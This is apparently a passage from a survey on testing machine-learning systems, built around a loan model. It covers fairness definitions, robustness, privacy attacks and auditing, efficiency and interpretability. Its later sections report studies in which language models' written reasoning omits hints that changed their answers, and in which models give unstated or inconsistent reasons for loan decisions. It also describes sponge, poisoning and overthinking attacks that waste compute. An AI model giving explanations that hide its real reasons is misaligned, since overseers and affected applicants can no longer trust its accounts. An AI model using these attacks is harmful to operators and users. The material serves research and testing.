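Another approach applies different definitions of fairness to different outputs. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require calibrated scores but equal error rates in the final decisions. The lender might report calibrated scores to its loan officers and equalise the error rates when it turns scores into approvals. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the approvals, so repayment rates among approved borrowers would still differ between groups.

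### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. As Chouldechova recounts, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to be rated low risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated.

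Chouldechova checked these claims on ProPublica's data for 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had their statistics right. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity whenever the cut-off for "high risk" was 4 or more on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed between black and white defendants across the range of cut-offs. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but the error rates differed significantly at 7 too.

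The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With reoffending in place of repayment, the equation's *p* / (1 − *p*) term is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had identified the same share of reoffenders in each group, predictive parity would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. It actually identified a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

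On the same data, COMPAS therefore failed equalised odds but satisfied predictive parity. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between groups, no repair could have made it pass both tests unless its predictions were nearly perfect. A bug report labelled only "unfair" is incomplete, because a developer needs to know which definition of fairness the system violates.

Both definitions have a reasonable argument behind them. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if a score means different things for different groups, a judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Equal error rates matter more when a high score leads to punishment. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating lengthens a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate receive more extra time on average than non-reoffenders in the other group.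 The gap is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the added time. With false positive rates of 40% and 20% and an added 12 months, it is 2.4 months per person. If a high score led to extra support instead, a false positive might be an advantage.

Neither side's statistics can correct for a biased label. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism in this setting as future arrest. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the difference between 51% and 39%, the error rates and the predictive values all partly reflect policing. Hiring data have a similar problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Sariola and others resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but data from an audit study showed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

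### Individual fairness as a robustness condition

A model can treat individuals unequally even when its totals for each group are equal. The loan model could refuse a woman and approve a man with identical finances in one town, do the reverse in another, and still have the same error rates for both sexes.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as a limit on such differences:

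*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

*M*(*x*) gives the probability of each decision for person *x*, *D* measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and *d* measures how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A model that gives everyone a definite yes or no would have to give the same decision to any two applicants less than 1 apart, so Dwork and colleagues let the model decide partly at random.

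Dwork and colleagues call choosing the measure *d* one of the most challenging aspects of their framework and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could supply it. Zhang and colleagues describe a survey in which about 200 people divided loan money between two applicants and clearly preferred to split it in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. This suggests that *d* should include repayment rates, but it doesn't show how much weight they should have relative to income or existing debt.

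Most testers avoid the question with a narrower definition, which *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls typical: the prediction must stay the same when only the protected attributes change. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, set out a slightly broader version next to global robustness. With *x*ₛ for the protected attributes and *x*ₙ for all other features, the two conditions are:

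- *Robustness*: for every *x* and *x*′, if ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε, then *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′).
- *Fairness*: for every *x* and *x*′, if ‖*x*ₙ − *x*′ₙ‖ ≤ ε and *x*ₛ ≠ *x*′ₛ, then *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′).

A robustness test of the loan model might change an applicant's income by $50, while a fairness test changes the applicant's sex and may also change the income by up to $50. Researchers disagree about which condition is the special case. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) classes individual fairness as a kind of global robustness. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) treats global robustness as a form of fairness, and *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes robustness as fairness with no protected attributes. The distinction matters little because all three papers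 compare predictions for pairs of inputs.

The two requirements have different reasons, though. A robustness test usually assumes that the change is too small to affect the correct answer. A patient's sex can affect the correct diagnosis, so a medical model that doesn't take it into account may be less accurate. A lender that bars its model from responding to sex does so for ethical or legal reasons, which would apply even if sex helped predict repayment.

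Changing only the protected attribute also has a serious flaw. A model that never receives the applicant's sex passes automatically, even if it relies on occupation or another feature that reveals sex. Counterfactual fairness, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, is meant to fix this by changing the related features too. If being a woman makes certain occupations more likely, the tester changes the occupation along with the sex. This requires a causal model of which features influence which.

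Data alone often cannot supply a causal model. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, ran a causal discovery algorithm on US census records, and it could not determine whether gender influences occupation or the other way round. They generated new data from each version of the causal model and tested the common advice to keep all non-protected features. Dropping features often made the trained model less fair on data from one version, by up to 0.15 on a measure of equal opportunity, but always made it fairer on data from the other.

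### Testing fairness and robustness together

Because the two conditions have the same form, researchers can use tools developed for one on the other. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) already applied techniques from adversarial robustness to individual fairness. Athavale and colleagues join two copies of a network and use a verifier to search for a pair of inputs that breaks either condition. Some flips at the decision boundary are unavoidable, so they count a pair only if the model is confident about at least one of the two predictions. They built the method into Marabou, an existing verification tool, and tested it on four networks.

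A verifier normally stops at the first violation, so the lender cannot learn from it whether violations are rare. Zhao and colleagues measure how common violations are in tree ensembles, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Such a model divides all possible inputs into boxes and makes the same prediction for every input in a box, so their tool can compare pairs of boxes instead of individual inputs. The tool can also measure robustness by ignoring the protected attributes.

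Changing the gender in a model trained on the COMPAS data left the prediction the same for 98.5% of possible inputs. The figure was 97.8% for a German credit dataset and 100% for US census data. These percentages cover all possible inputs, including combinations of features that no real person has, so they do not measure how many people the models would treat unfairly.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead changed the protected feature in real test records. In models trained the ordinary way, this altered the outcome for more than 74% of records in a law school dataset but only about 3% in a census dataset. Testers therefore cannot infer from one model that the protected feature has little effect in another.

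Clemont, a tool by Gupta and colleagues, checks a model's decisions while the model is in use. It stores every decision and, when a new case arrives, searches for similar past cases with a different outcome. It can monitor for individual unfairness in lending or robustness failures in image recognition, depending on how the user defines similarity. Because it doesn't examine the model's internals, it can handle networks with more than 350 million parameters, far more than most verifiers can.

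In the experiments, training methods designed for robustness or fairness reduced the violations, but many remained. When two similar applicants get different answers, the monitor cannot determine which answer is wrong, and the first applicant may have been refused months earlier. A lack of alarms may only mean that no sufficiently similar pair has applied yet.

Monjezi and colleagues considered fairness and robustness together, testing whether methods for making models fair keep working when the dataset changes slightly. They examined eight practices on six tasks. Two established methods that adjust a trained model's decisions, including the group-specific cut-offs proposed by Hardt and colleagues, failed in most cases. A lender that has equalised its error rates across groups for last year's applicants should therefore measure them again for this year's.

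### Differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues point out that their definition of individual fairness generalises differential privacy. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. Differential privacy requires nearly identical training datasets to produce similar distributions of trained models. A randomised training algorithm *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

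Pr[*A*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Suppose training without a borrower's record has a 1% chance of producing a model that is unusually confident about that borrower. Including the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, because *e*¹ is about 2.7, and to at most 54.6% if ε is 4.

The same factor limits what an attacker can learn about whether the borrower's record was in the training data. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that it was can become at most 73% sure if ε is 1, but at most 98% sure if ε is 4.

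DP-SGD, a common private training method, limits each record's influence on any single update to the model's weights, then adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, often most for small groups. Developers usually rely on a slightly weaker guarantee with a second number, δ, which is a small probability by which the bound may be exceeded.

The definition does not protect facts that a model would have learned anyway. If seasonal workers often default, a private model may still learn this and predict that a particular seasonal worker will default, whether or not that person's record was in the data.

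No test of a single trained model can establish differential privacy, because the inequality compares the probabilities of outcomes under two datasets, and a trained model is only one outcome from one dataset. A program that ignores its data and always outputs the same weights is perfectly private, with an ε of 0. A second program that copies details from its records could happen to output the same weights on one particular dataset, even though it is not private.

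Establishing differential privacy requires a mathematical proof about the algorithm and a check that the code implements that algorithm. Like model relevance, differential privacy is a property of how a model is made, so it fits awkwardly into Zhang and colleagues' list, which they present as conditions for a trained model.

### Membership inference and extraction

A tester can still show that a model leaks. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest attack exploits overfitting. If the loan model is right for 99% of its training records and 90% of new ones, the attacker could guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model predicts it correctly, and that it wasn't otherwise. With equal numbers of training and new records, these guesses would be right 54.5% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected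 by chance.

Stronger attacks compare the target model with reference models that the attacker has trained, some with the record in question and some without it. If the target behaves more like the models trained on the record, the record was probably in its training data. Training reference language models takes a great deal of computation, so researchers had either used weaker attacks, some of which did little better than chance, or tested only small models.

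Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the attack's reference models on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5).

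This is only partly reassuring, because an average can hide a few texts that are very easy to identify, and the largest model in the experiment was small compared with the leading commercial ones. The result does show that a tester learns little when a low-compute attack fails, because a stronger one may succeed.

Extraction goes further than membership inference because the attacker recovers the content of a training record instead of guessing whether a known record was used. With a language model, the attacker may supply the start of a text and see whether the model continues it word for word. A correct continuation proves a leak only if the text was hard to predict, because many models could complete a famous quotation or a standard contract clause without having memorised a private copy.

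Testers avoid this problem by planting canaries, which are made-up texts that appear nowhere else. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work on measuring unintended memorisation. The lender could add an invented customer with a random six-digit code to the training text and later ask the model for that customer's code. A model that had not memorised the record would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly. A model that answers incorrectly might still reveal the code in response to another prompt.

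### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Privacy auditing turns the success of an attack into a lower bound on ε. An auditor puts some canaries into the training data, leaves others out, and has the attack guess which were included. Under ε-differential privacy, the share of included canaries that the attack flags can be at most *e*^ε times the share of omitted canaries that it flags, so

ε ≥ ln(share of included canaries flagged / share of omitted canaries flagged)

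If the attack flags 50% of the included canaries and 5% of the omitted ones, ε must be at least ln 10 (about 2.3), ignoring sampling error. A developer who promised an ε of 1 has made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise. The result is consistent with a promised ε of 4 but does not prove it. Tools such as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) automate the calculation and add confidence intervals.

Early audits repeated training many times with and without a canary, which is impractical for a large model. Newer audits plant many independent canaries in a single run and use the guesses about all of them as the sample. This does not contradict the point about single models, because the auditor has to control the training data and even then can only refute a guarantee.

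*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It describes how to fine-tune a pretrained model on emails that contain canaries, with or without private training. Some canaries are generated texts, which the researchers keep only if a language model assigns their endings moderately low probability, because such texts worked well in earlier experiments.

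Audits usually find much less leakage than the guarantee allows. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for a guaranteed ε of 4, the best earlier audits that used only a model's outputs gave a lower bound on ε of about 1.3. Audits with access to the model's internals reached about 2.2. These bounds correspond to *e*^ε factors of about 3.7 and 9, compared with the permitted 54.6.

Either the guarantee is too pessimistic for realistic attacks, or the audits miss some of the leakage. Weak audits explain at least part of the gap. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better-designed canaries raised the audits' lower bound for image models, sometimes several times over. The improvement was less consistent at an ε of 1, probably because the added noise hid most of what the model had memorised. A lender should therefore base its promise to customers on the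 proven ε and use the audit to look for errors in the code.

### Is a data leak a privacy failure or a security failure?

By Zhang and colleagues' definitions, a leak is a privacy failure if it exposes private data, and a security failure if someone manipulated the system or gained illegal access. Some leaks violate both requirements, and others violate only one:

- *A break-in.* An intruder copies the lender's training records from a server. This is a security failure because the access was illegal, and a privacy failure because the intruder now has personal data. Yet the training algorithm is as differentially private as before, since ε does not describe the server.
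- *An accidental disclosure.* A customer asks the lender's chatbot an ordinary question, and it repeats another customer's account number from its training data. This is a privacy failure. Nobody manipulated anything or gained illegal access, so by the definition it is not a security failure.
- *A stolen formula.* A rival breaks in and copies the lender's method for setting interest rates. This is a security failure, but it reveals nothing about any person.

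Membership inference is harder to classify. An attacker who sends the loan model permitted queries to find out whether a neighbour has borrowed money is an adversary, but has not obviously manipulated a component or accessed one illegally. Confidentiality is part of security in both the ISO/IEC quality model and the AI Act, so the attack would be a security failure under either.

Classifying failures by what they damage, as with robustness and security, gives a clearer answer. The attack exposes a fact about the neighbour, so it is a privacy failure. A break-in that exposes customer records damages both security and privacy, and should count as a failure of both. The lender would need to record it under both headings anyway, because the repairs are different. Better access controls would have stopped the intruder but would not have prevented the chatbot's disclosure. Private training would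 have made that disclosure less likely but would not have protected the records on the server.

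## Efficiency and interpretability: cost and understanding

A loan model can be correct, robust, fair and private, and still keep applicants waiting or leave them not knowing why the lender refused them. Efficiency is probably the easiest of the eight properties to measure, because a tester can record how long the model takes and how much it costs to run without knowing the right answer. Interpretability is among the hardest to measure, because it depends on what a person understands.

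### From speed to cost

Zhang and colleagues define efficiency as the speed with which a system builds a model or makes predictions. An efficiency problem occurs when either process runs slowly or never finishes. They add that efficiency sometimes matters more than accuracy. For example, developers may compress a large model so that it runs on a phone in a reasonable time, and accept some loss of accuracy.

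Two models may both answer in half a second, but one may need far more memory, electricity or hardware. Later lists therefore cover more than speed. Lewis and colleagues separate response time from resource use, and the draft of ISO/IEC 25059 adds environmental sustainability.

The monetary cost of using language models is easy to see because providers charge by the token. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) reports that a million output tokens cost $1.50 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and $270 with the much more capable GPT-5.5 Pro. Reasoning models also write intermediate steps before they answer. Providers often hide these steps but still charge for them, so two identical answers can have very different prices.

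### Why the average is not enough

Latency is the time between a request and its answer. The lender promised applicants an answer within ten seconds and set a half-second limit for the model. Suppose it applies that limit to the average prediction time. A tester times 1,000 predictions and finds that 985 take 0.2 seconds and 15 take 12 seconds. The mean is (985 × 0.2 + 15 × 12) / 1,000, or about 0.38 seconds, so the model passes. But each of the 15 slow predictions took longer than the ten seconds the lender had promised applicants for the whole process.

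Testers catch this with percentiles. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, is 12 seconds here, while the median and even the 95th percentile are 0.2 seconds. A small test can miss the problem. If 1.5% of requests are slow, a test of 100 requests has about a 22% chance of including none of them. The slow requests may also share a cause, such as a long credit history, in which case the same applicants would wait every time.

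Throughput is the number of cases a system handles in a given time, and it can improve while latency gets worse. A model that processes applications one at a time, in 0.1 seconds each, handles 10 per second. If it processes them in batches of 100 that take two seconds each, it handles 50 per second, but every applicant waits at least two seconds. The lender needs one-at-a-time processing on a quiet day and may need batches on a busy one, because a queue grows whenever applications arrive faster than the model can process them.

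Cost per task is the total bill divided by the number of tasks, but counting only successful tasks is more informative. Suppose one language model summarises bank statements for 10 cents each and gets 90% right, while another costs 6 cents each and gets 50% right. The first costs about 11 cents per correct summary and the second costs 12 cents, excluding the cost of finding and fixing errors.

These figures all depend on the hardware, the number of simultaneous users and the inputs as well as the model, so a tester has to report all three conditions.

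### Inputs that waste time and energy

Some people choose inputs to make a model run as slowly or use as much energy as possible. Shumailov and colleagues called such inputs sponge examples in 2020. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that they work because two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of time and energy. One reason is that some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy to process.

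According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original sponge examples raised the energy use and latency of language models about 30-fold when attackers had access to the models' internals. Attackers without that access used a single input to raise a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

An attacker can also cause the problem during training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) made models use more energy on every input, not just specially designed ones. The attacker needed to control only a few updates to the model, and the attack could remove almost all the benefit of specialised chips.

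Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because the length of their reasoning varies so much with the input. Kumar and colleagues added distracting material to documents that a model consulted while answering questions. The number of reasoning tokens rose 13-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another, yet the answers remained correct. A user with a flat-rate subscription might notice only a delay, but the company running the application would pay for the extra tokens, and its other users might also have to wait longer.

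Similar waste occurs without an attacker. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems, making them impossible to solve. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on these problems, compared with 1,226 on solvable ones, and identified the missing information only 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which was not trained for long reasoning, wrote about 200 tokens on either kind and identified the gap 46.9% of the time. OpenAI's o1 identified the gap more often than GPT-4o, so long reasoning did not always cause the failure. These models are now old, but the test is still useful because real users often leave out information.

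By Zhang and colleagues' definitions, the attack on reasoning models is both an efficiency failure and a security failure, because somebody manipulated the system's data to make it run slowly. The unsolvable problems cause only an efficiency failure. The robustness formula does not detect the attack, because the answers are as correct as before and *r* is therefore 0.

Other classifications do not settle the matter. ISO/IEC 25010 lists availability under reliability, but security specialists usually treat attacks on availability as security problems. The security company Adversa AI reports that NIST's list of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes energy-latency attacks. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes excessive reasoning as an inefficiency that can become a security problem once a system is in use.

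If testers classify failures by what they damage, both cases are efficiency failures. The lender could cover them with one requirement, such as a limit of 2,000 tokens per application. It would still need to record whether there was an attacker, because screening documents for planted material would not help with an honest but incomplete application. But if the limit cuts the model off before it answers, the lender pays for an empty response, which turns the efficiency failure into a correctness failure.

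### What it means to understand a decision

Zhang and colleagues describe interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. They divide it into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which is other information people can derive from the model.

The simple loan model from the discussion of robustness is transparent. It predicts repayment if income minus twice the debt, in thousands of dollars, is more than 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 18 scores 4, and anyone can check by hand why the model predicts default. A lender that uses a large neural network instead might run a separate tool to explain the prediction. The tool might identify debt as the main reason, but this post hoc explanation may be wrong.

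Access to a model's workings does not guarantee understanding. Even if the lender published all the weights of its neural network, an applicant would still not know why the network predicted default.

Fairness has several competing formulas, but interpretability has no agreed one, partly because its definition includes an observer. A list of weights may help a developer and mean nothing to an applicant, so the same explanation would deserve a different score for each. The word "cause" is also ambiguous, because a loan refusal depends on the applicant's debt, the lender's cut-off and the past borrowers whose records shaped the model.

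An explanation can also be convincing without being true. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising the distinction between plausible explanations, which satisfy people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. If the loan model relied on postcode but its explanation named debt, most loan officers would probably find the explanation plausible.

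### How testers check explanations

The most direct faithfulness tests alter the features that an explanation names. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) lists two such measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 70% chance of default, and the explanation names debt and a recent missed payment.

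- *Comprehensiveness*: the tester replaces both features with neutral values. If the predicted chance falls to 25%, the drop of 45 points suggests that the model really used them.
- *Sufficiency*: the tester keeps these two features and neutralises all the others. If the predicted chance is still 67%, the two features account for nearly all of the prediction.

These tests can mislead when features overlap. If income and job title carry much the same information, removing income alone may change the model's output little, even though the model uses it. Neutral values can also create an applicant unlike any real one, and the model's response to that applicant may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

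For images, explanation tools often produce an attribution map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. A sanity check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map looks much the same, it cannot be explaining what the model learned, and may only be tracing the edges of objects in the image. Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

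User studies measure understanding directly. The lender could show explanations to one group of loan officers but not to another, then ask both groups to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. If the first group predicts better, the explanations probably helped. The lender should also include cases where the model is wrong, because a persuasive explanation can make people more willing to accept a mistake. Asking the officers whether they liked the explanations would measure only their plausibility.

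Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar prediction test in *Would this change your answer?*, with AI systems in place of the loan officers. They first collected unexpected behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find out what affected each behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. With the function's parameters named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

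They then asked another AI model to predict, from the original conversation and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely linked them as cause and effect. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. An explanation method that finds planted behaviours may therefore be much less useful for those that arise naturally.

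A good score on one test does not show that an explanation is suitable for every use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a medical model may correctly cite the facts that support its diagnosis, yet fail to identify a realistic change that would make another diagnosis more appropriate. It recommends scoring the two abilities separately.

### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

A reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, can leave out things that influenced the answer, even though it looks like an explanation. The usual test is to plant a hint in the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

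*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. One attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another presented it as the model's own earlier choice. In 10,276 runs, a written hint appeared to change the answer, and an AI judge decided whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

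The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied by hint: it was 35.5% for the supposed earlier choice and 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second classifier gave an overall figure of 82.6% for the same texts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here but 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which also found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

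A simpler keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An applicant who sees only the final answer would miss much of what the reasoning contains.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the hint test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that reasoning can also mention a hint that had no influence. The first point is fair if people expect only a partial explanation, since no short text could list everything that affected an answer. But a partial explanation would not help an applicant if it left out the factor that changed the decision.

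Contradictory answers can provide evidence of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both questions about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. For one question it compared their hemispheres, and for the other it argued that the comparison made no sense for places so far apart.

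The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the contradiction was frequent and matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They acknowledge that the contradictions might instead arise because changing the wording leads a model to recall different facts. The low rates for reasoning models do not contradict the hint studies, because a model can answer consistently and still fail to mention something that influenced its answer.

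A third approach tests whether the written steps affect the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier versions, which replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler or asked for an answer without it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) intervened inside the model instead. They gave two small models lookup puzzles about invented words, then replaced the internal activity at one written step with activity from a run where that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to a specific new one.

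Qwen3-4B's answer switched as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the replacement was made at a random position. The usual test, editing the written text, gave 88.2% and so overstated how much the model relied on its steps. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones. The puzzles were artificial, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary reasoning, but they show that written steps can strongly affect the answer without fully determining it.

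### An unmentioned reason for refusing a loan

In the experiment most relevant to the lender, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) had seven language models approve or reject up to 2,500 invented loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and compared the decisions. They reported a factor only if it significantly changed the approval rate and the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

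Five models favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points but usually did not cite gender. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other, though either explanation would have looked reasonable on its own.

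The edits may have changed more than the intended factor, although the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors after checking for this. To test the method, they also instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, and the method detected 85% of these preferences.

### The right to an explanation

EU law can require an explanation. The main ruling for credit scoring is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too poor. When she asked for the reasons, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

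The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this gives them a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complex.

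The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed with different data. The lender could tell the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 18 that the simple model would have predicted repayment if the debt had been below 15.

Companies cannot avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the dispute.

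In effect, the ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. The weights of a neural network might be faithful but too hard to understand, while a language model might write a fluent paragraph that is unfaithful. The bank-loan experiment suggests that a lender should not rely on a language model's explanation without testing it.

### Is a missing explanation a failure in itself?

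One view is that poor interpretability is harmful only because it hides other failures. On this view, an applicant loses nothing by not knowing how a model works if it is correct, robust and fair. The Court's reasoning partly supports this view, since the Court says the main purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision. Explanations are also not the only way to find hidden failures. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found the effect of religion by comparing decisions, after the models' own explanations had failed to reveal it.

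The other view is that a missing explanation is a failure whenever somebody is entitled to one. This fits the definition of a failure as behaviour that does not meet a requirement. The Austrian customer was entitled to an explanation from the company whether or not her score was right.

The second view is more convincing for automated credit decisions, because the law makes the explanation a separate requirement. The first view is usually enough for a model that sorts holiday photos. But the legal duty falls on the company rather than the model, so a lender may be able to meet it with an opaque model if it can reliably find out which changes to an application would have altered the decision. A lender with a transparent model could still fail to meet the duty if it sends applicants only the formula.

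## Experiments that change one property and measure the others

Researchers can test whether the eight properties are separate by changing a model to improve one property and measuring the others before and after. Usually some of the others change too, though often only slightly, and sometimes for the better.

### Sixteen ways to repair a model

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods for correcting a trained network's wrong predictions. In an earlier interview study, practitioners said they avoided such methods because researchers had tested each one on different data, sometimes repairing a model with part of its own test set, and because a repair might damage other properties.

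The methods fall into three types. Six model-level methods retrain or adjust the whole network, often with added or reselected data. Two layer-level methods use mathematical solvers to find a small correction to one part of the network. Eight neuron-level methods locate and change the individual weights that seem responsible for the errors.

You and colleagues applied the methods to five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network that reads handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet. They used separate images for repairing a model, choosing the best repaired version and testing it, and ran each method three times.

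| Type of method | Average change in accuracy | Errors corrected | Test images that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer-level | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron-level | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The changes in accuracy are relative to the starting accuracy. The results omit five cases in which a repair cut accuracy by more than 10%. All five involved model-level methods, so the results make these methods look safer than they are. Including the five cases would lower the model-level average to about −1.5% or less, the worst of the three. Repairs corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases with usable results.

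The researchers measured robustness by how often an adversarial attack succeeded, and fairness by a version of the equalised-odds gap. Methods that did well on one measure often did badly on another. HUDD, which retrains a model on images similar to its typical failures, raised accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some pictures have no colour, but it made the models less robust on every dataset. INNER, a neuron-level method, narrowed the fairness gap between racial groups by a third on a set of face pictures, but on handwritten digits, attacks on the repaired model succeeded for 99.7% of the test images.

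Results also varied by dataset. Apricot, a model-level method, corrected more than 70% of the errors on handwritten digits, raised accuracy by 1.18% and made the model much more robust. On CIFAR-10S it corrected only 2.6% of the errors and slightly lowered accuracy, and on ImageNet it ruined the model.

For each measure, You and colleagues sorted the methods into groups whose results did not differ significantly. No method was in the top group on every measure, and the researchers conclude that no single approach repairs errors well, improves accuracy and preserves robustness, fairness and backward compatibility (whether the repaired model keeps the original model's correct answers).

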